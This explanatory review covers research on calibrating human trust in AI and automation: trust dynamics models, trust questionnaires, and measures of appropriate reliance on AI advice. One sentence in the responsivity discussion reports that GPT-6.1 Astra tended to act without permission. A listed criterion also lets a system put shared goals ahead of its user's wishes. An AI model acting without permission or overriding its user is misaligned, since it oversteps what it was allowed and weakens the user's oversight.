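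*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured automation bias among pathologists and other medical experts. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI system's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25 per cent. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38 (about 7 per cent of all assessments). Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent. It seemed to make them larger, but the sample was too small to test this statistically.

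A person can use a system sensibly and still lose some right answers to bad advice. Suppose a doctor is right on 75 per cent of clear photographs, the mole program is right on 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. If she always follows the program, she gives up a right answer for a wrong one in 7.5 per cent of cases, but gains a right answer in 22.5 per cent. The pathology experts gave up more right answers than they gained, so changing their minds did not help them overall.

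*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much better results from a trial of an AI system for lung pathology. Pathologists became less accurate after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of observations, and improvements were more common. Only 0.2 per cent of observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. These figures do not mean that the pathologists were better at resisting bad advice, because people have few chances to follow wrong advice if a system is rarely wrong. A fair comparison of automation bias would count only the cases in which the advice was wrong.

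Researchers can create more such cases by deliberately making the advice worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects named in its title, so average accuracy can improve even when physicians rely too much on wrong answers.

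AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they do not know. In an experiment with 863 people in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), some participants received AI advice and some were rewarded for accuracy. Without the reward, advice reduced the rate of "I don't know" responses by about 30 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 17. The reward cut the loss of accuracy to about 11 points, but did not make people with advice significantly more willing to say that they did not know.

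Prompts that make people stop and think are one possible remedy, but they could do harm when the advice is good. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. If the physicians were rejecting its correct answers, a prompt that made them more sceptical would have lowered their accuracy further.

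## How trust changes with use

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. Trust affects whether a person relies on a system, reliance affects how much of its work she sees, and what she sees changes her trust. This loop can correct mistaken trust or preserve it. For example, a doctor who rejects the mole program's advice today may still know little about it in a year, because she has given herself few chances to see whether it is right.

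### How mistaken trust can last

Suppose the program makes three errors on the first ten clear photographs a doctor gives it, and she stops using it. She has seen it get only seven out of ten right. If she had given it another 90 clear photographs and it had performed at its usual 90 per cent, she would have seen 88 right answers out of 100. Because she stopped, she cannot find out that the early errors were bad luck.

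How much people can learn about a system they don't rely on depends on the kind of system. Lee and See point out that people can watch a system that highlights possible targets without acting on what it highlights, but they cannot watch an automatic pump controller at work while they run the pump by hand. This may be one reason why operators' trust does not fully recover when a controller becomes more reliable. In the last of Lee's four experiments with a pasteurisation plant, however, operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it. Low trust is therefore most likely to perpetuate itself when people switch a system off or never open it.

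High trust can hide errors. Suppose another doctor follows the program on 100 blurred photographs, and it gets 40 of them wrong. She picks ten at random, checks them thoroughly and finds four errors. If she assumes that the other 90 answers were right, she will estimate that the program is 96 per cent accurate. Counting only the ten she checked gives the correct figure, 60 per cent. A few checks can reveal the problem, as long as she does not count unchecked answers as correct.

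Even a careful doctor who uses a program to check moles for cancer may learn of its false alarms sooner than the cancers it misses. If the clinic sends only the moles it removes to the laboratory, the results show within days which ones were harmless. A cancer that the program missed may not be found for months, perhaps at another clinic. A doctor who follows the program's advice could therefore conclude that it is too cautious while it is missing cancers.

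The loop can also turn a small difference between people into a large one. If one operator begins with slightly more trust than another, she may use the automation while the other works by hand. Lee and See suggest that her trust may then grow as she watches the automation work, while the other operator's declines. They also warn that an operator whose trust lags behind changes in a system's capability may rely on it after it has begun to fail and avoid it after it has been repaired.

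### Lee and Moray's equation

In 1992 Lee and Moray estimated how trust changes from one trial to the next as operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. The operators completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that the experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. One fault lasted for a single trial and the other for all of a day's trials, according to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024).

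Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation with its estimated coefficients, which come to:

trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.296 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.013 × performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before it. Performance is the plant's efficiency as a percentage. Fault is 0 when the pump works properly, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when its output differs from the operator's setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent. The full model adds a random term for influences that the equation leaves out.

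The first term makes trust change gradually, because it carries over 57 per cent of the previous rating. That rating already reflects the previous fault, and the positive coefficient on the previous fault cancels part of the fault's carried-over effect, so trust recovers faster than it otherwise would. The negative coefficient on previous performance likewise cancels part of the carried-over effect of performance.

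If performance stays at 70 per cent and no faults occur, predicted trust settles at about 8.0. Suppose a fault of size 4 then occurs for one trial and cuts performance to 60 per cent. Predicted trust falls to 4.4 (0.570 × 7.97 − 0.740 × 4 + 0.062 × 60 − 0.013 × 70). The table shows predicted trust over the next four trials.

| Trial | Fault | Performance | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 70% | 8.0 |
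| During the fault | 4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| First trial after | 0 | 70% | 7.2 |
| Second trial after | 0 | 70% | 7.6 |
| Third trial after | 0 | 70% | 7.7 |
| Fourth trial after | 0 | 70% | 7.8 |

Most of the lost trust returns at once, and the remaining gap then shrinks by 43 per cent with each trial. If the fault continued instead, trust would keep falling towards 2.7. If the operators learned to work around it and brought performance back to 70 per cent, trust would rise, but only to about 3.8. This roughly matches Lee and See's summary of the research, in which trust dips and recovers after a temporary fault but keeps falling after a lasting one until operators understand it and adapt.

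The equation goes back only one trial because, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. An older fault still has some effect on trust through the trust ratings that followed it.

The model fits one plant, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it does not explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms. With these coefficients, steady performance above about 88 per cent also gives a trust score above 10, the top of the scale. Lee and Moray told their operators to assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that these instructions may have led operators to tie their trust ratings to performance more closely than they would have unprompted.

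The equation also covers only part of the loop, because it has no term for whether the operator used the automation. Gao and Lee later added this link in a model that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe. In this model, trust moves gradually towards what the operator believes the automation can do, and self-confidence towards what she believes she can do by hand. Her preference for the automation is her trust minus her self-confidence. If a controller gives her no information while it is off, nothing prompts her to change her belief about it or her preference.

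### Failures and recovery

In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault has the same effect on the fifth trial as on the fiftieth, and a gain in performance raises trust as much as an equal loss lowers it. Later research suggests that people react more strongly to bad performance than to good. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites several experiments in which failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes switching between linear equations to reproduce this asymmetry, with separate coefficients for each person.

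*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) takes a Bayesian approach, in which each success or failure updates a person's trust. Trust can be pictured as the share of good points in a tally of good and bad ones. Suppose a doctor has nine good points and one bad point for the mole program, so her trust is 90 per cent. If a success adds one good point and a failure adds three bad ones, one error lowers her trust to 69 per cent, and it takes 27 successes in a row to restore it. The same error would lower the trust of a colleague with 90 good points and ten bad ones only to 87 per cent.

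In this model, early failures therefore lower trust more than later ones. To some extent they should, because a person with little experience learns more from each case. Giving failures triple weight is harder to justify. A program that is right nine times in ten would earn nine good points for every three bad ones, so the doctor's trust would approach 75 per cent instead of 90. If errors could do serious harm, she has reason to demand a higher chance of success before she follows the program, but not to underestimate that chance.

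Trust also changes differently from person to person. Dekarske and colleagues describe research that grouped people by how their trust changed over time, into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". A single curve fitted to everyone might not describe any of these groups well.

Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles alongside an automated searcher. The searcher reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the odd circles it had found, depending on its colour, and moved in one of three patterns. Participants completed 63 trials and rated their trust in it after each. Its capability changed from trial to trial for one group and every 21 trials for the other. A model that took the order of events into account predicted trust better than one that treated each trial separately, but it worked best for the group whose searcher changed from trial to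 trial. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people may give too much weight to recent trials. If so, a doctor's trust in a program that made three errors in a month could depend on whether they came at the start or the end.

Prior knowledge can soften the effect of a failure on trust. In a driving simulator, 31 people rode in a highly automated car and repeatedly rated their trust on a seven-point scale. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway, slowed down and stopped safely at the roadside. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after the car's next successful overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the drive, it did not differ significantly from that of people who had seen no malfunction. A second request to take the wheel lowered trust for longer, and it had not recovered by the final rating.

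A follow-up study with 47 people tested the effect of prior information. Before the drive, some learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. When the malfunction occurred, their trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among people without this preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The warning did not significantly lower trust before the drive.

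These groups had only 11 or 12 members each, and the design cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice stop. The stop was also harmless, so steady trust was reasonable if the drivers had learned that the car fails safely. The ratings do not show whether they would have recognised an unsafe failure. An hour in a simulator or three days in a laboratory also reveals little about how a doctor's trust changes over years of using a program, through several versions.

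### Repairing trust and reducing it

De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) propose in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* that team members build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that depends on how their past dealings went. A person with plenty of it may overlook a robot's mistake that would otherwise end the cooperation. They recommend trust repair, such as an apology or an explanation of what went wrong, when trust is lower than the robot deserves, and trust dampening, such as a warning that the robot may fail at the next task, when trust is too high.

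Whether repairing trust is appropriate depends on what caused the failure. If the mole program's maker has corrected a fault, repairing trust would help a doctor who still avoids the program, because she now trusts it too little. But an apology that restores her trust while the fault remains makes matters worse. Goodwill carries the same risk, since it can lead her to excuse errors she should learn from.

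The loop suggests that trust can be repaired without persuasion. The doctor could make her own decision first, let the program assess the same photograph, and compare both with the laboratory result when one arrives. This would give her evidence of whether the corrected program was any better, without her having to rely on it.

### Responsivity instead of calibration

Repair and dampening both take the system's capability as given and aim to move the person's trust towards it. Erin Chiou and John Lee, a co-author of the 2004 review, questioned this aim in 2021 and argued that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the people who work with it. Much earlier research, including Lee's own, treats the operator as a supervisor who receives information about a machine and decides whether to use it. This supervisor can adjust her trust but has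 little influence on what the machine does next.

Chiou has since developed the idea with Jessica Lee in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, which defines responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, within particular goals. They argue that people doing complex work will always lack some information and will sometimes have to make hard decisions even with all the information the machine can provide. More information may tire them and tempt them to hand over both the work and the feeling of responsibility for it.

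In the mole example, a doctor whose trust matches the program's accuracy on both clear and blurred photographs is right 87 per cent of the time. A responsive program would ask for a sharper photograph whenever it received a blurred one. If the doctor could always supply one, the program would be right 90 per cent of the time. Improving how the doctor and the program work together would then help more than adjusting her trust any further.

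Chiou and Lee accept the criticism that the idea needs a form that people can test. They have begun with five working criteria:

- **Ability:** the machine has the resources for the task and gives timely notice when it does not.
- **Human-centred:** it anticipates the person's needs and notices when she has missed a signal.
- **Collaboration:** it is clear who does what, and the machine takes initiative only where that suits the situation.
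- **Contextualisation:** it monitors its surroundings, the person's feedback and changes in its own capabilities.
- **Prioritisation:** it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with those of the person using it.

They report substantial support for all five in the research literature, but have yet to turn them into a scoring scheme and test it with participants. By the last criterion, a program may also be responsive even when a user has good reason to distrust it. For example, it might put a clinic's shared goal of shortening its waiting list ahead of a doctor's wish for more time with a difficult patient.

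### When the right answer is unknown

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol take the objection further. They argue that a focus on trust hinders bidirectional alignment, in which people and AI systems adapt to each other, because it reduces a decision to whether the person should accept the system's output.

In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about the distance, but that is little help in judging whether she made a good decision. She could also have waited, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker.

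Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people can list the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which they cannot. Calibration suits small worlds because it requires a correct answer to judge the system against, a standard that stays the same, and a fixed set of goals and options. In a large world there may be no correct answer, and the system itself can change what the person wants. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI to help at two further levels: choosing how to decide (for example, by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating) and working out which goals and alternatives matter.

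Benk and Sokol acknowledge that success is hard to judge if a good process is enough. The hiker's decision might then count as a success despite her injury, which would strike most people as absurd. They also argue that calibration needs more than better mathematics. Guo and colleagues, for example, offer a framework that compares people's reliance with an ideal decision-maker's. Benk and Sokol say such a framework assumes known values for the outcomes, so it works only once someone has settled what the problem is.

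A better reply is that the hiker had reason to trust the tool to find the shorter path, but not the safer one. If she treated its answer as advice about safety, her trust lacked functional specificity. With appropriate trust, she would have known that the tool had not answered her question, although that alone would not have shown her what else to consider. Appropriate trust in Lee and See's framework also includes temporal specificity, so they did not ask people to match their trust to a fixed capability.

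Responsivity can make a system more useful, but users still need calibrated trust to judge when to rely on it. A program that asks for a new photograph whenever it detects blur will sometimes miss the blur, and the doctor needs to know how often. An assistant that anticipates what its user wants can guess wrongly, and the more it does without asking, the more harm a wrong guess can do. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, tended to go ahead without permission, so its greater initiative called for closer checking.

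The reply is weaker when the system influences the standard used to judge its advice. Suppose a patient asks an AI assistant whether to have a harmless but unsightly mole removed. How the assistant describes the scar may affect how much she minds having one. No laboratory result can then show that the advice was right, and her later satisfaction may partly reflect what the assistant told her to value. It makes more sense to ask whether the conversation covered the alternatives and left her free to change her mind.

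Calibration matters more when the same kind of question comes up repeatedly, someone can eventually check the answers and a wrong one could do serious harm, as in diagnosing melanoma. A responsive process matters more when people are still working out their goals or can change how the system works with them. One consultation may involve both. A doctor needs to know how far to trust a diagnostic program's finding that a mole is harmless before she and the patient discuss whether to remove it, because even after a careful discussion they could decide to leave a melanoma in place.

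## How to measure whether trust was appropriate

A questionnaire can measure whether an explanation raised users' trust in the mole program. To judge whether the rise was appropriate, researchers also need to know what the program can do. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, therefore excluded experiments that only compared trust with and without an explanation. It included studies in which researchers also established what the system could do and compared this with people's trust.

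### What trust questionnaires ask

Wischnewski and colleagues found the scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury most often, in 16 studies. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, some favourable, such as that the system is dependable, and some unfavourable, such as that it is deceptive or that the person is wary of it.

Other questionnaires measure a wider range of things. Madsen and Gregor's includes how well people understand the system and how attached they feel to it, and Körber's includes what people think of the developers' intentions. McKnight and colleagues separate faith in technology in general from trust in the reliability and functions of one product. Some researchers ask a single question of their own because it interrupts the task less, but one answer is a less reliable measure than several.

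People with the same total score may trust different things. One doctor may think the mole program is accurate but doubt its maker's motives, while another likes the maker but doubts the program, and both may score 4.5. Many scales have separate questions on performance, process and purpose, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analyse the answers separately. Two teams that did so, one studying emotions and the other trust repair, found that effects differed across these three aspects of trust.

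### Comparing ratings with the system

A researcher who knows the program's accuracy still cannot judge whether trust was appropriate by subtracting one number from the other, because nobody has shown that a trust rating of 5 out of 7 corresponds to any particular accuracy. Most of the studies in the survey avoid this problem by giving some people a reliable version of the program and others an unreliable one, then testing whether the first group trusts its version more.

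A comparison between groups can show only whether trust moves in the right direction. Suppose users rate their trust at 5.8 for a mole program that is right 90 per cent of the time, and at 5.2 for one that is right 60 per cent of the time. The better program gets the higher rating, but users may still trust the worse one far too much.

Some researchers instead change a system's reliability several times for the same person and calculate how closely her trust follows. Merritt and colleagues call this trust sensitivity, and it resembles what Lee and See call resolution. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that a very sensitive person may overreact to each change and so make worse decisions, a limitation that resolution shares.

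Another approach is to work out the best behaviour in advance and measure how far people depart from it. Jensen and colleagues asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check themselves or give to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images a participant should give the aid at each level of its reliability. In one condition, giving the aid 18 images would count as overtrust and giving it 10 as undertrust. But a participant who gave it 18 might have wanted less work rather than trusted the aid too much.

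Goroza and colleagues plan to measure trust, reliance and capability on the same scale in their sorting game. Suppose the automated agent, Otto, can sort 50 per cent of the pieces in time, and a player rates it at 50 but hands over 80 per cent of the work. Her trust matches Otto's capability, but her reliance exceeds both. Researchers would need a questionnaire to measure her trust and a record of her choices to measure her reliance.

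### What people report and what they do

Researchers distinguish between perceived trust, which is the attitude people report, and demonstrated trust, which researchers infer from people's behaviour. Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 40 per cent measured perceived trust, 26 per cent measured demonstrated trust, 20 per cent measured both, and the rest were theoretical.

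The two measures are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which means that differences in what people said accounted for 18 per cent of the differences in what they did. This correlation is still much stronger than the average of .15 that Patton calculated from earlier studies.

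In the same experiment, people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it slightly more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. A researcher who treated a high rating as success might therefore prefer the explanation that led people to check less.

In Lee and See's terms, "demonstrated trust" is a misleading name because the behaviour it describes is reliance, which can occur without trust. But behaviour is easier than a trust rating to compare with the program's performance, because a doctor's decision on a particular mole can be right or wrong.

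### Rules for choosing between oneself and the machine

*Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) combines attitude and behaviour in one set of rules for classifying trust. The researchers devised the rules for an experiment in which 160 people estimated the calories in pictured meals with an AI agent's help, and chose each time whether to rely on the agent or on themselves. The rules classify a person's trust by who she thinks is better at the task, who is actually better, and whom she selects.

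| Who she thinks is better | Who is better | Whom she selects | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | AI | Appropriate trust |
| Herself | Herself | Herself | Appropriate trust |
| AI | Herself | AI | Overtrust |
| Herself | AI | Herself | Undertrust |
| AI | Herself | Herself | Inconsistency with a good outcome |
| Herself | AI | AI | Inconsistency with a good outcome |
| AI | AI | Herself | Inconsistency with a bad outcome |
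| Herself | Herself | AI | Inconsistency with a bad outcome |

Suppose T is a person's trust in the agent, B is her belief about her own ability, and W(agent) and W(human) are how well each actually does the task. Overtrust, for example, means that she trusts the agent more than her own ability (T > B), she is actually better at the task (W(human) > W(agent)), and she selects the agent.

Suppose a doctor is right on 75 per cent of moles and uses a program that is right on 60 per cent of blurred photographs. If she thinks the program is better than her and follows it on a blurred photograph, she overtrusts it. If she thinks the same but decides for herself because she has to sign the diagnosis, her choice is good but inconsistent with her belief. Someone who saw only a record of her choices could mistake the second case for well-judged caution.

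Inconsistency need not be irrational. The paper gives the example of a driver who has no doubts about automatic gears but changes gear by hand because he enjoys it. Other people hand over a decision to avoid being responsible for it, even though they think they would make it better themselves.

The rules test whether a person is right about who is better, she or the agent, rather than whether she knows how reliable the agent is. On clear photographs, where the program is right 90 per cent of the time, a doctor who believes it is never wrong overtrusts it by 10 points, but her trust still counts as appropriate when she follows it. This is close to Wisniewski and colleagues' idea of judging the decision instead of the attitude. The rules do not cover someone who thinks that she and the agent are equally good. If they really are equally good but she thinks one is better, a choice that fits her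 belief counts as appropriate and the other choice counts as an inconsistency with a good outcome.

The rules apply only when people must choose between their own judgment and the machine's. In many experiments, people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer, so researchers can see more than which judgment they chose.

### Changing a wrong answer and keeping a right one

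In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues propose two measures for such experiments. Both use only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right.

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answer, right advice, right final answer) ÷ (all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

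Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which she holds firm:

relative self-reliance = (right first answer, wrong advice, right final answer) ÷ (all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice)

A person who always corrects her mistakes when the AI is right, and never abandons a correct answer when it is wrong, scores 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who follows all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. Neither measure means much alone, because a person can get a perfect score on it without evaluating the advice.

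These measures leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree. If both are right, the person's final answer doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. Simpler measures include these cases, so people can appear to have judged the advice well when their answers merely match it. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness.

Leaving cases out also makes the scores less stable. If a skilled participant answers 20 questions and the AI is wrong on only two of those she first got right, her relative self-reliance can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The cases that remain also differ from person to person, since they depend on each person's first answers. A beginner's relative AI reliance may be based largely on easy questions, and an expert's on the few she got wrong at first.

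### One hundred hotel reviews

Suppose a person judges whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake, then sees an AI system's answer and decides whether to change her own. Her first answer is right in 50 cases and the AI's is right in 70. They are both right in 30 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in another 40, and only she is right in the remaining 20. When they agree, she keeps her answer.

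Without an explanation, her relative AI reliance is 0.45 and her relative self-reliance is 0.75. When the AI explains its answers, her relative AI reliance rises to 0.75 and her relative self-reliance falls to 0.45.

| Type of case | Number | Right in the end, without explanation | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, AI is right | 40 | 18 | 30 |
| She is right, AI is wrong | 20 | 15 | 9 |
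| Both right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 63 | 69 |

Her accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent with the explanation because she followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Without the explanation, she switched to the AI's answer in 45 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and 25 per cent of those where it was wrong. With it, she switched in 75 and 55 per cent. The difference is 20 percentage points both times, so she became no better at telling good advice from bad. She still gained because the AI was right twice as often as it was wrong when they disagreed. A researcher who looked only at her accuracy could easily conclude, wrongly, that the explanation had helped her see when the AI was right.

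If she had followed the AI every time, she would have scored 70 per cent. The explanation therefore moved her most of the way to a score she could have reached without reading any reviews. If the proportions had been reversed, with 20 cases of right advice and 40 of wrong advice, the same change in behaviour would have lowered her accuracy by six points.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a real experiment with a similar pattern. Relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they showed only the features behind the advice. Relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant but imprecise. The first could be anywhere from 0.3 to 32.9 per cent, and the second from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent.

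In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong.

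### Separating discrimination from readiness

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate these two things. Researchers developed it for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, where an operator can report more real blips simply by reporting more of everything. Here the "signal" is advice that would correct a wrong first answer. Switching to it is a hit, so relative AI reliance is the hit rate. Switching to wrong advice is a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

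The theory assumes that each piece of advice makes the person feel, more or less strongly, that she should switch. Right advice tends to produce a stronger feeling than wrong advice, but some wrong advice produces a stronger feeling than some right advice. She switches whenever the feeling exceeds some threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she switches more often to both right and wrong advice, but she is no better at telling them apart.

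Discrimination is the distance between the average feelings for right and wrong advice, in units of their spread. Researchers call it d′ ("d-prime") and calculate it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. It gives 0 for a rate of 50 per cent, about 0.67 for 75 per cent and −0.67 for 25 per cent. In the example, d′ is z(0.45) − z(0.25) without the explanation and z(0.75) − z(0.55) with it, and both equal 0.55. The threshold is usually measured by adding the two z values, halving the sum and reversing its sign. This measure falls from 0.40 to −0.40 while d′ stays the same, so on this account the explanation affected only her threshold.

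A quicker check is to subtract the false alarm rate from the hit rate. This is the same as adding relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, then subtracting 1. A person who switches at random scores 0, however often they switch. In the hotel example, the score is 0.20 both with and without the explanation.

The two checks can give different results. If she switched on 95 per cent of right advice and 75 per cent of wrong advice, the difference would still be 0.20 but d′ would be 0.97. The same percentage gap produces a larger d′ near the ends of the scale, because a person who already switches most of the time has little room to switch more. d′ also assumes that her feelings about right and wrong advice both follow a normal curve with the same spread, which a researcher can hardly test with only a few cases per person.

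### How much each kind of mistake costs

Neither d′ nor the rates measure how well the person could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker. It begins with a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance, under which people should follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

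The hotel example has the same contradiction. With the explanation, the person scores 69 per cent and the AI alone scores 70, which suggests that she should follow the AI more. But 21 of her 31 wrong final answers repeat the AI's mistakes and only 10 come from rejecting good advice, so by this count her main fault is following it too much.

Guo and colleagues resolve this by asking what the person could have known when she decided. They define her reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she takes the AI's answer. In the example, she does so in 23 out of 60 disagreements (38 per cent) without the explanation and 41 out of 60 (68 per cent) with it. The appropriate level is the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, her first answer and the AI's, knows how often each is right in such cases, and chooses the one more likely to be right.

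The AI is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements, so if nothing about a review indicates whose answer is better, the ideal decision-maker always follows the AI. A person who follows it in 68 per cent of the disagreements therefore relies on it too little, even though most of her errors come from following it when it is wrong.

Now suppose the AI is better with long reviews. Of the 60 disagreements, 40 concern long reviews, and the AI is right about 35 of them. The other 20 concern short reviews, and the person is right about 15. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on long reviews and the person's first answer on short ones. This gives 35 + 15 right answers, plus the 30 on which both were right, so accuracy is 80 per cent. The appropriate reliance level is now 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent, and a person at 68 per cent relies on the AI slightly too much. The same behaviour can therefore count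 as underreliance or overreliance, depending on what information was available.

Guo and colleagues call the 80 per cent the rational benchmark. The baseline is the better of the AI alone and the person alone, here 70 per cent. The 10-point difference is the most that combining the AI and the person can add.

They then split the person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts by imagining someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but in the best possible cases. The gap between the benchmark and this imaginary person is reliance loss, the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the imaginary person and the real one is discrimination loss, the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

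Without the explanation, the person follows the AI 23 times. The imaginary person would follow it on 23 long reviews and get 20.125 of them right on average. She would keep her own answer on the other 17 long reviews, getting 2.125 right, and on all 20 short ones, getting 15 right. Adding the 30 shared right answers gives an accuracy of 67.25 per cent. The same calculation for following the AI 41 times gives 79.5 per cent.

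| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 80% | 80% |
| Best result at her reliance level | 67.25% | 79.5% |
| Her result | 63% | 69% |
| Reliance loss | 12.75 points | 0.5 points |
| Discrimination loss | 4.25 points | 10.5 points |

Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the 10 points that combining the two can add, so that they can compare experiments. The explanation has almost eliminated the reliance loss, but the discrimination loss has more than doubled even though d′ has not changed. This is because when she seldom followed the AI, even perfect selection of cases could not have gained her much. Now that she follows it about as often as she should, choosing the right cases would gain her 10.5 points. Discrimination loss measures the points she loses by failing to distinguish when to follow the AI, while d′ measures how well she can distinguish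 this, so researchers need to make clear which one they are reporting.

The split also suggests different remedies. A person who underrates the AI in general might only need to see its accuracy on past cases, while one who follows it in the wrong cases needs help telling when it is right, or a reason to make the effort. In the hotel example, another explanation that only made her trust the AI more wouldn't help, but a note that the AI does badly on short reviews could gain her up to 11 points.

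Explanations can only help real people use information they would otherwise miss. They cannot raise the benchmark, because the AI produces them from the case and its own answer, and the ideal decision-maker already has both.

Guo and colleagues measure losses by payoff, so a serious error can count for more than a trivial one, and the measure does not penalise people for harmless mistakes. For example, if the AI and the person were both guessing, any level of reliance would do equally well, so departing from the "correct" level would not reduce the payoff.

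They reanalysed three published experiments with this method and found sources of loss that had been left out of the original interpretations. But the method requires researchers to decide what an ideal decision-maker could have learned from each case. If the reviews in the example contained subtle signs that identified every right and wrong answer, the benchmark would be 90 per cent instead of 80, and someone close to the old benchmark would seem to fall well short of the new one.

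### Three views of the same eight outcomes

In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) start instead from the power that technology has over people's judgement, which they call dominance. Its harmful form is automation bias, and its helpful form is what they call algorithm appreciation, in which people accept advice that improves their decisions. They developed statistics and diagrams for both and applied them to four medical case studies.

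Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, compare this view with two others. The traditional view considers only the advice and the final answer. Raees and Papangelis call Schemmer and colleagues' view the appropriateness view. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
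|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
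| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
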